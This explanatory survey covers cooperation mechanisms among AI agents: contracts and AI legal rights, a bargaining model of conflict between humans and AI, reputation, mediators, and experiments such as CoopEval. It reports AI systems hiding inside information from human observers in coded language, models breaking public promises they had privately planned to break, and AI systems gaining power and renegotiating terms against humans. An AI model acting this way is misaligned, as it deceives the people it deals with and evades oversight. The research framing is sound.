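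Threatening an AI system with legal penalties does little to deter it if it already expects to be shut down. A right not to be shut down would burden humans, who couldn't credibly promise to honour it as the system grew more capable. Salib and Goldstein instead propose rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. The law already gives these rights to corporations, and in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI they also compare AI systems to nation-states.

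They don't expect humans and AI systems to sign an enforceable peace treaty, since after a serious breach there might be nobody left to sue. Courts could enforce smaller deals, such as computing power in exchange for a medical treatment. Each deal would benefit both sides, and the more deals the two sides expected to make, the more each would lose by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights rests on a formal model and on analogies with human societies, where trade may make war less likely. Humans would still write the laws and could confiscate an AI system's property, so the rights depend on a credible promise from humans to respect them. Salib and Goldstein can answer that confiscation would end a profitable relationship, but this deters humans only while they expect to gain more from trade than from confiscation.

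Most current agents don't need such rights to use contracts. An agent's owner can sign for it and take the 8-point penalty if the agent withholds. Rights for the agent would matter if it had goals and resources that its owner didn't control.

To trade, people also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that people may keep a comparative advantage, meaning that they give up less than the AI system does to perform some task. Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or make 10 inspections in an hour, while a person can do one of either. To make one inspection, the system gives up 10 reports and the person gives up only 1, so both gain if the system trades 5 reports for an inspection. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee the person a living wage, and the system has no reason to trade if it could profit more by taking the person's land or electricity.

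### Trades that people misjudge

People who accept a deal expect to gain from it, but they may be wrong. The more capable the other party, the better it can predict and exploit such mistakes. Even in Anthropic's friendly office market, the stronger model got better prices than the weaker one. People may also fail to notice what their own agents are telling each other. The Foresight Institute describes an experiment by De Witt and colleagues in which an AI system had negative inside information about Microsoft that it was not supposed to reveal. When asked for investment advice, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. Human observers could not decode the remark, but a second AI system worked out the warning.

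People could protect themselves by comparing several offers, starting with small and reversible deals, and asking their own AI adviser to check the terms. Courts can also set aside contracts obtained by fraud. These protections should catch many bad bargains, particularly if the loss shows up quickly. But a person who relies on an adviser needs one that is loyal and understands what would be good for them. So although voluntary exchange lets people trade with systems whose goals they don't share, they still need at least one system whose goals they can trust.

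### Shifts in power

A bargain can also fail because one side grows stronger after signing it. Goldstein argues that AI systems could gain power quickly as developers train them with more data and computation, as new abilities appear suddenly, and as the systems help to improve themselves. Humans would then expect the stronger AI systems to renegotiate the agreement on terms worse for humans.

The war model shows when this expectation rules out a deal. Suppose humans and an AI system divide a pot worth 1 in each of two periods. A war in the first period reduces each pot to 0.8, and the winner takes both. The AI system has a 20% chance of winning now, so humans expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 per period from fighting immediately, or 1.28 in total. If they keep the peace and the AI system's chance of winning rises to 90%, it can leave them with only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 in the second period. Even if it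 gave them the entire first pot, they would get only 1.08 in total, so they would do better to fight at once.

If the AI system's chance rises only to 50%, humans can still secure 0.4 in the second period. The best peaceful offer is then worth 1.4, which is more than 1.28. Gradual changes can therefore leave room for a bargain, a point Goldstein takes from earlier work on war. For this reason, he suggests capping increases in AI capabilities. But a cap may be hard to negotiate, because any agreement over how far an AI system may improve itself, or whether humans may switch it off, would change the balance of power.

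A profitable trading relationship may also give the party gaining power less reason to demand new terms. This supports the case for AI contract rights. But if AI systems eventually need very little from people, trade will restrain them least when they have the greatest advantage in a conflict.

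## Repeated play, reputation and delegation to a mediator

A contract with side payments works only if somebody can collect the payments, but agents can also support a norm without them. Agents that expect to meet again can make their future cooperation depend on what the others do now, and agents that keep changing partners can consult a record of past conduct. Agents that meet only once can hand their decisions to a mediator, a third party that cooperates on their behalf if enough of them take part.

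### Playing again with the same partners

Suppose the five agents repeat their shared project, and after each round another follows with probability δ. Each agent contributes as long as everyone has contributed in every earlier round, and withholds forever once anyone has withheld. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger.

An agent that always contributes earns 10 points in each round that takes place. Counting the current round, it can expect 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ) rounds, and therefore 10/(1 − δ) points. An agent that withholds earns 16 points at once and nothing afterwards, because the other four stop contributing. Contributing is at least as good if

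10/(1 − δ) ≥ 16, which means δ ≥ 3/8.

At a continuation probability of exactly 3/8, the agents expect 1.6 rounds, worth a total of 16 points to a contributor. They don't need to expect many rounds, but they must not know which round is the last, or cooperation would unravel from the end. The 3/8 figure also depends on all five agents being willing to contribute, and a permanent non-signer raises it for the other four.

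A contributor that nets 6 points instead of 10 can infer that someone withheld, which is enough to trigger the punishment even if no one knows who it was. The threat is credible because an agent that contributed while the others withheld would lose 6 points. But the punishment harms innocent agents as much as the defector, and one mistake ends the project permanently.

Under a milder strategy, the agents would withhold for one round and then resume. A defector would gain 6 points now and lose 10 in the next round, if there is one, so δ would have to be at least 0.6 for the threat to deter defection. With two rounds of punishment, the threshold falls to about 0.42. Agents that forgive quickly need to be more confident that they will meet again.

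Direct reciprocity means treating a partner according to how it treated you. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the partner's previous move. It did particularly well in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma. Between two agents, tit-for-tat punishes only the agent that defected. In the five-agent project, when one agent responds to a defection by withholding its contribution, each of the others gets 4 fewer points, whether or not it had contributed.

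### Records that follow an agent to new partners

Many agents will deal with each other only once. They can still cooperate through indirect reciprocity, in which an agent helps those that have helped others. This requires some record of a new partner's past behavior.

A first-order record lists only an agent's own actions. Suppose agent A cheated someone, and agent B refuses to cooperate with A as punishment. When agent C later meets B, B's record shows the refusal but not the reason for it. C may then punish B, and another agent may punish C. If B expects this, it has a reason to cooperate with A to keep its own record clean, and A goes unpunished.

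A higher-order record also includes what B's partner had done earlier, and what that partner's partners had done. This lets the agents use a rule called standing. Everyone starts in good standing, and an agent loses it only by defecting when all its partners are in good standing. B can refuse A without losing its own standing, so the threat against A becomes credible.

The rule requires a lot of information. To judge whether A's original refusal was a breach, an agent must know the standing of A's partner at the time, which depends on still earlier encounters. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues use for their proofs, an agent that loses its standing never regains it. The rule also works less well in groups. If agents regrouped into new projects of five, one member in bad standing would stop the whole project, because the others can't withhold the benefit from that member alone.

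### Delegating to a mediator

A mediator can make cooperation stable in a single round. It publishes a plan, and each agent then chooses whether to delegate its decision to the mediator or act for itself. For the shared project, the plan could be to contribute for all five agents if they all delegate, and otherwise to withhold for everyone who delegated.

If the other four agents delegate, the fifth earns 10 points by delegating too. If it withholds on its own instead, the mediator withholds for the other four and everyone earns 0. If fewer than four of the others delegate, the mediator withholds for every agent that did, so the fifth gets the same result whether it delegates or withholds. An agent therefore never does worse by delegating than by withholding, and it does better if everyone else has delegated.

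The mediator needs to see who has delegated, and the agents need to trust it to follow its plan. It doesn't need to punish anyone or control agents that don't delegate. The plan is fragile because one agent that refuses or makes a mistake stops all contributions. A mediator that still contributed for four delegators would avoid this, but the fifth agent would then earn 16 points by staying out.

### The CoopEval experiments

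Tewolde and colleagues compared repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts across four social dilemmas. In their prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the other gets nothing. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the seller who named the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who then decides whether to share the proceeds. The public goods game works like the five-agent project, but with three players and contributions multiplied by 1.5.

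The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They instructed every model to maximise its own points, and for most mechanisms they had the models play in every possible combination. In the repetition and reputation games, they told the models that each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and showed them the last three rounds. They ran the reputation game with a first-order record and with a higher-order record.

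In theory, all the mechanisms can support cooperation. Suppose a game has an equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers. Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts and mediators can each make the better outcome a subgame-perfect equilibrium, one that doesn't rest on empty threats. Repetition and higher-order reputation can do the same if another round is likely enough. For a first-order record, or a history cut off after a fixed number of rounds, they prove only that the outcome can be an ordinary equilibrium, which may rest on empty threats. This weaker result applies to the models' three-round histories.

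The table gives average scores on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The figures for individual games are the average payoffs in each game, converted to the same scale.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | All four games |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
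| Reputation, higher-order | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, first-order | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, including those that answered without reasoning first. Li and Shirado saw far more giving from most models that answered this way, but they tested mostly different models and did not assign them a selfish goal.

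Repetition worked well in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game but recovered only a third of the possible gain in the public goods game, where contracts did much better. The public goods game is the closest of the four to the five-agent project, so the overall average of 0.59 probably overstates how well repetition works for groups. The averages for repetition and mediation have standard errors of 0.14 and 0.08, and a different choice of games could reverse their order.

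Reputation did worst, and the models' behavior didn't match the theory. Scores were slightly lower with higher-order records, which in theory should raise them. In the prisoner's dilemma with first-order records, the average payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as the probability of another round rose from 70% to 90%, although a longer expected future should also help. The models even cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models handle long histories badly, and that a few defectors may be enough to undermine cooperation for everyone when partners keep changing.

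### What happens when better-earning models spread

Owners may replace a model that earns little with one that earns more. To simulate this, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and ran 1,000 steps in which models with higher payoffs gained a larger share. Without a mechanism, the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02 as the more cooperative models disappeared. With repetition it rose from 0.59 to 0.99, and with mediation or contracts it rose to almost exactly 1. The researchers couldn't run this test for reputation, where a model's payoff depends on a population of changing partners.

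So the same selection that spreads defection in a social dilemma without a mechanism can spread cooperation once one is added. A model that exploits weak partners may do well at first and then run out of them. In one public goods example with contracts, Qwen earned the second-highest payoff in the initial mix but finished second from last. The result covers only these six models, starting in equal shares. None had been fine-tuned to exploit the others, and a population that began with mostly defectors might have stayed that way.

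### How often models accepted a contract or mediator

Tewolde and colleagues had the models design the contracts and mediators. Each player proposed one and could vote for any number of proposals, and the proposal with the most votes went into the game. In most games, at least one proposal had every player's approval between 70% and 90% of the time. The exceptions were mediators in the public goods game and contracts in the trust game.

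All players then accepted the winning contract even more often. GPT-4o and Qwen had more trouble with mediators and did not consistently delegate to the winning one. Tewolde and colleagues think this explains why contracts outperformed mediation in the initial mix of models, since the two mechanisms did about equally well after selection reduced the share of weaker models.

The quality of the proposals varied by game. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. In the trust game, every model except Claude made cooperation stable in only 50% to 67% of its contracts. But a group needs only one good proposal, as long as its members recognise it.

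These acceptance rates depend on a rule that favours signing, because a contract took effect only if every player signed. CoopEval offers little evidence about how often models would sign if a contract could take effect without them.

Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. For example, an agent gains nothing by delegating if nobody else does. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible, but the large differences in the table show that models often fail to reach it.

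The researchers also left out some of the hardest practical problems. A program enforced every contract, as in Christoffersen and colleagues' experiments, and carried out each mediator's plan exactly. The models were told to maximise points, so the researchers did not test agents that refuse for other reasons, such as thinking a norm unfair. Developers have since replaced the tested models with newer ones, which may play differently.

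### Gossip among agents

Reputation can work better if agents describe one another's conduct in words. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested this in a donation game. A donor can accept a loss to give its partner a larger gain. No two agents meet twice, and donors and recipients swap roles before each new pairing. After each decision, the recipient posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism.

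A donor that gives now pays the cost and can expect the benefit in the next round, when it is a recipient. If γ is the weight it places on that next round, giving pays when

γ × benefit ≥ cost, or γ ≥ cost/benefit.

An agent loses 6 points by contributing to the shared project and gains 16 from the other four agents' contributions. The ratio of loss to gain is 3/8, the same as in repeated play.

Zhu and colleagues prove that gossip can support cooperation under this condition if recipients report honestly. In their equilibrium, recipients have no reason to lie because their reports don't affect their own payoffs, but in a real market an agent might profit from a false report about a competitor. The strategy in the proof also has the weakness of a first-order record. It punishes any donor reported for refusing, even one that refused a known defector, so a donor would do better to help the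 defector and protect its own reputation.

A message in plain language can avoid that problem by giving the reason for a refusal. When Zhu and colleagues replaced each message with a single digit, 1 or 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents shared a convention for what the digits meant. Even with the convention, several models did worse than with full messages, which suggests that the extra context helps, although the experiment doesn't isolate which part matters.

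Without gossip, six of the eight models never donated, while GPT-4o mini donated 36% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8%. With gossip, five models donated at least 94% of the time, and the other three between 60% and 73%. DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode went from 0% to 100%. But when the game had a known last round, the reasoning models mostly did not donate even with gossip, while some chat models kept giving. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models respond more strongly to incentives and are not inherently less cooperative. This sensitivity to incentives may also explain part of the gap that Li and Shirado found, since their single-round game gave a selfish player no reason to contribute.

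The researchers then added an agent that always defected and never posted a message. The other agents gave it less and less as bad reports accumulated. In another test, two attackers always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. Agents running on most of the models still earned more than the attackers, because they compared the public reports with their own experience.

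These results are much better than the reputation scores in CoopEval, but the games, models and instructions all differ. Zhu and colleagues told their agents that messages would stay on record permanently and might affect how others treated them, which is a fairly direct hint that a good reputation is valuable. Each agent also made only four decisions as a donor per run. Finally, a donor can refuse one bad recipient without hurting anybody else, which contributors to the shared project cannot do.

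### Cooperating with a similar agent

Two agents that run on the same model may make the same choice without any record or mediator. If an agent knows this, it can reason that if it cooperates, its partner probably will too. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory, because the agent treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. A causal decision theorist would object that the choice doesn't affect what the other agent does, so defecting still gives the agent a better outcome.

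*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) turns the evidential argument into an equilibrium concept. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma plan to cooperate, but one considers defecting and assumes that the other would also defect with probability *p* and otherwise cooperate. Defecting then earns 1 point with probability *p* and 3 points with probability 1 − *p*, or 3 − 2*p* on average. Cooperating earns 2, so it is better if *p* is above 1/2. In the five-agent project, an agent that stops contributing can expect 16(1 − *p*) points instead of 10, so contributing is better if *p* is above 3/8.

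The researchers told nine models that the other player's decision-making was between 0% and 100% similar to their own. Six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of cases, but stopped cooperating at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. In a public goods game with three players, similarity was much less effective at producing cooperation.

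A similarity score is useful only if it measures something relevant to the decision. When Kundu and colleagues told the models that a score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude still cooperated at high scores. Of the five models in this test, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 identified such a score as meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

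Kundu and colleagues also calculated real similarity scores by comparing the models' answers on existing tests. Scores based on moral dilemmas or personality questions led to average payoffs of 1.71 to 1.73 in the prisoner's dilemma. Scores from a very difficult knowledge test, on which the models' answers differed widely, led to an average of 1.02, close to the payoff from universal defection. The researchers rank the moral and personality scores second among the mechanisms in CoopEval, just above mediation, but they compare results from the prisoner's dilemma with CoopEval's average over four games. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, the average payoff was 1.77 with repetition and 1.83 with mediation, so these similarity scores would rank below both and above reputation.

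When the models judged similarity themselves from one another's answers and explanations, they gave high scores to nearly every model, including ones that behave very differently in the game. A model that cooperates because of a high score can therefore be exploited. GPT-5.4 mini would earn 3 points from such a partner, and the partner would get nothing. A dishonest agent could exploit partners in the same way by fabricating a score.

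## Prior agreements and the agents that refuse or fake them

The contracts in CoopEval cost the models nothing to arrange, and a program enforced them. Outside a test like this, someone has to pay for negotiation and enforcement, and other agents can refuse the agreement, pretend to accept it, or wait for someone else to arrange it. Researchers can use evolutionary game theory to work out which of these strategies spread when agents copy those that earn more.

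### Five strategies

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013), in *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*, built their model on a prisoner's dilemma that two agents play once. In their numerical case, an agent that cooperates loses 1 point and gives its partner 2. Each agent earns *R* = 1 if both cooperate and *P* = 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets *S* = −1 and the defector gets *T* = 2.

Before playing, an agent can propose that both commit to cooperating. Setting up the agreement costs the proposer ε = 0.25, and a signer that defects must give the proposer compensation of δ = 4. The population contains five strategies:

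- A proposer offers the agreement, pays the set-up cost if the other agent accepts, and cooperates. If the other agent refuses, the proposer doesn't play and both get 0.
- A plain cooperator accepts any offer and always cooperates, but never proposes.
- A plain defector refuses every offer and always defects. It is the model's non-signer.
- A false signer accepts the offer and then defects.
- A conditional signer accepts and cooperates if somebody else arranges the agreement. Otherwise it defects.

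The table shows what the agent in each row earns from the partner in each column. When two proposers meet, only one has to pay for the agreement, so each pays ε/2 on average.

| | Proposer | Plain cooperator | Plain defector | False signer | Conditional signer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Proposer | *R* − ε/2 = 0.875 | *R* − ε = 0.75 | 0 | *S* + δ − ε = 2.75 | *R* − ε = 0.75 |
| Plain cooperator | *R* = 1 | *R* = 1 | *S* = −1 | *S* = −1 | *S* = −1 |
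| Plain defector | 0 | *T* = 2 | *P* = 0 | *P* = 0 | *P* = 0 |
| False signer | *T* − δ = −2 | *T* = 2 | *P* = 0 | *P* = 0 | *P* = 0 |
| Conditional signer | *R* = 1 | *T* = 2 | *P* = 0 | *P* = 0 | *P* = 0 |

Plain defectors, false signers and conditional signers all earn nothing from one another. None of them proposes an agreement, so they all defect.

### Which strategies prevail

The simulations have 100 agents. One at a time, an agent compares its average payoff with another's and may copy that agent's strategy. If the other agent earns *d* points more, the probability of copying is 1/(1 + e^(−0.1*d*)). A lead of 1 point raises this probability only from 50% to about 52.5%, so a worse strategy can take over by luck.

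Han and colleagues therefore ask which of two strategies is more likely to take over when a single agent using it joins a population using the other. In a large population, this is the strategy that earns more when half the agents use each.

Suppose half are proposers and half are conditional signers. A proposer earns *R* − ε/2 from its own kind and *R* − ε from a conditional signer. A conditional signer earns *R* from a proposer and *P* from its own kind. Proposers have the advantage if

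(*R* − ε/2) + (*R* − ε) > *R* + *P*, which means ε < 2(*R* − *P*)/3.

Against false signers, the same comparison gives

(*R* − ε/2) + (*S* + δ − ε) > (*T* − δ) + *P*.

With the numbers above, this becomes 2δ > 2.375, so the compensation must exceed about 1.19. The next table gives the general conditions, where *b* is the benefit of cooperation to the partner and *c* is its cost to the cooperator.

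| Proposers prevail against | General condition | Numerical case |
|---|---|---|
| Plain defectors | ε < 2(*b* − *c*) | 0.25 < 2 |
| Conditional signers | ε < 2(*b* − *c*)/3 | 0.25 < 0.67 |
| False signers | δ > *c* + 3ε/4 | 4 > 1.19 |
| Plain cooperators | Never | – |

Plain cooperators outperform proposers because they benefit from the same agreements without giving up any payoff to arrange them. But they also cooperate with agents that have signed nothing, so the three defecting strategies can exploit them. Proposers can then displace the defectors. The simulated population moved through this cycle but consisted only of proposers most of the time.

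If the set-up cost rises above two-thirds of the net benefit, conditional signers start to dominate. They keep every agreement they sign, but once they have replaced the proposers, nobody is left to offer one and cooperation disappears. This is a form of second-order free-riding, since they benefit from enforcement but leave others to bear its cost.

Proposers can deal with this by refusing to play unless the other agent pays half the set-up cost. The conditions then loosen to ε < 2(*b* − *c*) and δ > *c* + ε/4. In the numerical case, the set-up cost can rise to almost 2 points instead of 0.67, but near that limit it uses up almost all of what the two agents gain by cooperating.

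### How much compensation stops false signing

An agent that has signed with a proposer earns 1 point by cooperating and 2 − δ by defecting, where δ is the compensation for breaking the agreement. It therefore does better to keep the agreement if δ is above 1. An agent that intends to defect anyway would get 0 by refusing to sign, so it does better to sign falsely if δ is below 2 and to refuse openly if δ is above 2.

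High compensation therefore gives false signers a reason to become open non-signers. This helps proposers in the model, because they lose nothing when somebody refuses. It would help much less in the five-agent project, where a non-signer can still collect 16 points.

False signers may also escape payment. Han and colleagues point out that if a proposer can collect only with probability *p*, its expected compensation, *p*δ, has to satisfy the condition. With δ = 4, proposers need to collect at least about 30% of the time. Larger compensation can make up for unreliable enforcement if the false signer can afford it. Once compensation is high enough, raising it further has little effect on how often proposers prevail, but the set-up cost still matters.

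### Paying before the other agent answers

The proposers above spend resources only after their offer is accepted. In practice, an agent may have to spend money or computation on a proposal before it knows whether the other agent will accept. *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2017) compared the two arrangements.

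They also allowed different strategies to settle into a stable mixture, which the earlier analysis had left out. Such a mixture is likely because a lone conditional signer among proposers earns 1 point while they earn 0.875. Its advantage shrinks as conditional signers become more common, since they earn nothing from one another. If proposers pay only after acceptance, the two strategies earn the same when the share of proposers is

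1 − (ε/2)/(*b* − *c* − ε/2).

With the numbers above, this is about 86%. If every proposer pays in advance, the share is 1 − ε/(*b* − *c*), or 75%.

When Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues removed the agents that accept agreements but don't propose them, proposers that paid after acceptance did well on their own, but plain defectors took over when proposers paid in advance.

The payoffs help explain the difference. Suppose 1% of a population are proposers and the rest are plain defectors. If proposers pay only after acceptance, they lose nothing when a defector refuses and earn 0.875 whenever they meet each other, so they do slightly better than the defectors and can spread. If they pay in advance, they lose 0.25 at nearly every meeting and average about −0.24, while the defectors earn about 0, so the proposers die out.

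Conditional signers defect when nobody proposes, so if they enter the same population they earn exactly what the defectors earn, and their number can grow by chance. A proposer that pays ε in advance and meets a conditional signer with probability *a* earns *a*(*b* − *c*) − ε on average. In the numerical case this is positive once conditional signers make up more than a quarter of the population, so proposers then recover their spending even though conditional signers free-ride on it.

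Agents that accept agreements but never propose them are less useful when the same two agents play repeatedly. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues gave each round a 90% chance of being followed by another, for an average of ten rounds. The set-up cost matters much less in these games because a proposer pays it only once, and proposers can keep defectors out without help from agents that only accept. Removing those agents usually increased cooperation.

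In some of these repeated games, agents sometimes defected by mistake and could pay to apologise, which kept the agreement going. If apologising cost less than roughly what cooperating did, the agents that took over the population were those that accepted agreements, defected every time and then apologised.

### Rewards and fines from an institution

An outside institution can also reward agents that keep agreements or fine those that break them. *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (Han, 2021) models an institution with a budget of *u* per agent. The institution spends a fraction α of its budget on agents that are willing to sign, and uses the rest either to reward signers that cooperate or to fine signers that defect.

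Rewards and fines give a signer the same incentive to keep the agreement. Defecting saves the signer the cost of cooperation, *c*, so in either case cooperating is better if (1 − α)*u* > *c*. But a reward also makes signing more attractive. A fine gives an honest signer nothing extra, and an agent can avoid it by not signing. Han found that rewards promoted cooperation better than fines when the budget was large enough, and that setting aside part of the budget to reward signing helped in both cases.

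*Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives* (Flores and Han, 2024) extended this idea to groups of five. In its model, 10,000 agents occupied a grid, where each played with its four neighbours and could copy one of them. An agreement took effect only if enough members of a group signed. Agents could cooperate or defect depending on whether it had taken effect, so a non-signer might cooperate without an agreement and defect when there was one.

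Without rewards or fines, a threshold of one or two signers favoured non-signers, while a threshold of four or five favoured signers. Most of these thresholds produced about as much cooperation as having no agreement. A threshold of three produced more because signers could survive alongside non-signers that adapted to the agreement, and both sometimes avoided being exploited by defectors.

Fines worked best when four or five agents had to sign. With lower thresholds, defectors could stay outside the agreement, where the institution couldn't fine them. Rewards produced similar levels of cooperation at every threshold, because a large enough reward could sustain signers even when non-signers exploited them. But fines had a clearer advantage over rewards when the threshold was four.

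A version of the five-agent project shows why non-signers respond differently to fines and rewards. A fine on signers that withhold works like the 8-point contract penalty discussed earlier. It keeps four signers contributing, but the fifth agent still earns 16 points by staying out. If an institution instead gives 8 points to each signer that contributes, the fifth agent would earn 10 + 8 = 18 points by joining.

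With all five agents in the agreement, this reward would take 40 of the 50 points they gain in total each round. Flores and Han don't deduct the institution's budget from the agents' payoffs, so their results don't establish whether a group could fund rewards for its own members. The results also depend on fixed neighbours. Cooperators on a grid can survive in clusters, but agents in an open market may have no stable neighbours to cluster with.

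When all five agents had to sign and fines were moderate, cooperation could survive even in projects that returned very little. False signers displaced honest signers, non-signers displaced false signers by avoiding the fines, and honest signers then displaced non-signers, restarting the cycle. A strong enough fine eliminated the false signers and ended the cycle.

### Declining to play after a refusal

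The success of the original proposers depends on what they can do after a refusal. If a plain defector rejects the offer, the proposer declines to play and both get 0. Suppose instead that the proposer had to cooperate anyway. It would get −1 and the defector 2. With half the population using each strategy, proposers would prevail only if

(*b* − *c* − ε/2) − *c* > *b*.

This is impossible whenever cooperation has a positive cost, even if agreements cost nothing to set up. Raising the compensation doesn't help, because the defector never signed an agreement and so doesn't owe any.

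A refused proposer can stay in the game if it has some way to deny the refuser the benefit of its cooperation. In the model by Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues, for example, it can play and defect, which gives both agents 0. Withholding cooperation is easy between two agents, but in the five-agent project it also hurts the other signers. Groups that can't walk away from a refuser therefore need a different solution.

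Letting agents leave after signing can also weaken an agreement. Song and Han (2025), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, let every agent exit for a payoff between those of mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Agents became slightly more willing to sign, but cooperation fell to nearly zero once signing carried even a small payoff deduction. Most agents preferred the certain exit payoff to the risk of cooperating with a defector. Unlike the proposers in the 2013 model, a signer that met a defector received no compensation.

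Song and Han then added an institutional reward. A strict rule rewarded only signers that cooperated, while a flexible rule also rewarded signers that left, so agents could sign, exit and collect the reward without ever cooperating. The strict rule produced more cooperation. The flexible rule could still leave the population better off when exiting was profitable and the budget was small, because making agents stay can waste a better opportunity elsewhere.

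With some agreements, the proposer doesn't need to walk away when the other agent refuses, because refusal doesn't allow anyone to exploit the proposer. *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (Ogbo, Elgarig and Han, 2020) studies firms that gain by choosing different technologies, one of which is more profitable. A proposer offers to pay the other firm for taking the less profitable one. If the technologies earn 6 and 2 points and the agreement costs the proposer 0.4, a payment of 1.8 leaves both firms with 3.8. If the other firm refuses, the proposer chooses the more profitable technology. The two firms may then compete, but the proposer hasn't given up anything the other could exploit.

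An agent's commitment can also influence a partner it did not choose. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, discuss games in which one player moves after seeing what the other has done. In a trust game, an investor has reason to entrust money to a partner committed to sharing the proceeds, but only if the investor can tell that the partner is committed. Commitment doesn't always benefit the group. A player known to reject unfair offers may secure a larger share of a fixed sum, which leaves less for the other player.

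### Language models that make promises

These evolutionary models are most useful for comparing incentives. Suppose owners keep the agents that earn the most. If arranging agreements costs too much, owners will tend to select agents that wait for others to arrange them, whether or not those agents are language models. The models can't predict how often a particular language model will sign an agreement or keep it, because they assume a short list of fixed strategies and that everyone understands what signing means.

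Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine frontier language models in six one-shot games. Each model publicly announced an action before choosing one, and the models departed from their announcements in about 56.6% of scenarios. That figure includes selfish changes as well as changes that helped the other players or harmed everyone. When most of the models broke a promise, they usually didn't mention it. Evolutionary models would predict plenty of false signing when breaking a promise carries no penalty, but they don't cover whether an agent recognises its own breach.

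In a separate experiment, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *When Agents Lie*) had three frontier models play six games for ten rounds each, and recorded each agent's private plan before its announcement. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90% of the announcements that agents later broke already conflicted with their private plans. This suggests that the agents usually hadn't changed their minds after making the promise. The finding is compatible with the earlier one, since a model can plan one action and announce another without describing this as breaking a promise.

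The same model could keep all its announcements in one game and break nearly all of them in another, so classifying a model as a false signer based on one game would be misleading. Some models treated announcements as binding, while others treated them as cheap talk, meaning statements that commit nobody to anything. This produced differences in earnings that appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

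Models can behave very differently within the same game. In a contribution game without communication, *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reports cooperation rates of 100% for Claude, 64% for DeepSeek, 16% for Grok and 0% for Qwen. When agents could exchange messages, Qwen made 143 explicit promises and broke 13.3% of them, a far higher rate than any other model. Despite its low cooperation rate, Grok rarely deceived anyone, so in the terms of the evolutionary models it behaved more like an open defector than a false signer.

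A realistic overall level of cooperation is also weak evidence that a model describes individual agents correctly. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared nine open-weight language models with people in repeated prisoner's dilemmas on networks. The language models could match how cooperation developed across a group of people without matching how individuals behaved. A simple evolutionary model could likewise reproduce a group's behavior while describing its members incorrectly.

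Agents may also break agreements they were never able to keep. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies promises that rely on abilities an agent lacks in its current deployment. For example, an agent might promise to check a server tomorrow even though it can't act after the conversation ends. Compensation could repay the other party, but it wouldn't deter an agent that doesn't know it can't keep its promise. The other party could protect itself better by checking what the agent can do before accepting the promise.

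## When a non-signer cannot be excluded

If a group can exclude an agent from a shared project, it hardly needs any other response when the agent refuses to sign, because the agent gains nothing by refusing. Exclusion also benefits the agents that carry it out, which is unusual.

*The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2013) compares exclusion with fines in an evolutionary model of a project like the five agents'. An agent that fines a defector loses points and gains nothing in return. Excluding a defector also loses the agent points, but it then shares the pot with fewer others.

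The difference is largest when nobody cooperates yet. In the five-agent project, a lone agent that contributes 10 points and fines the others gets back 4 and pays for the fines. A lone agent that contributes and excludes the other four keeps all 20 points, a gain of 10 before the cost of excluding them, so it profits if each exclusion costs less than 2.5 points. Exclusion can therefore spread through a population of defectors, whereas a rare punisher loses points.

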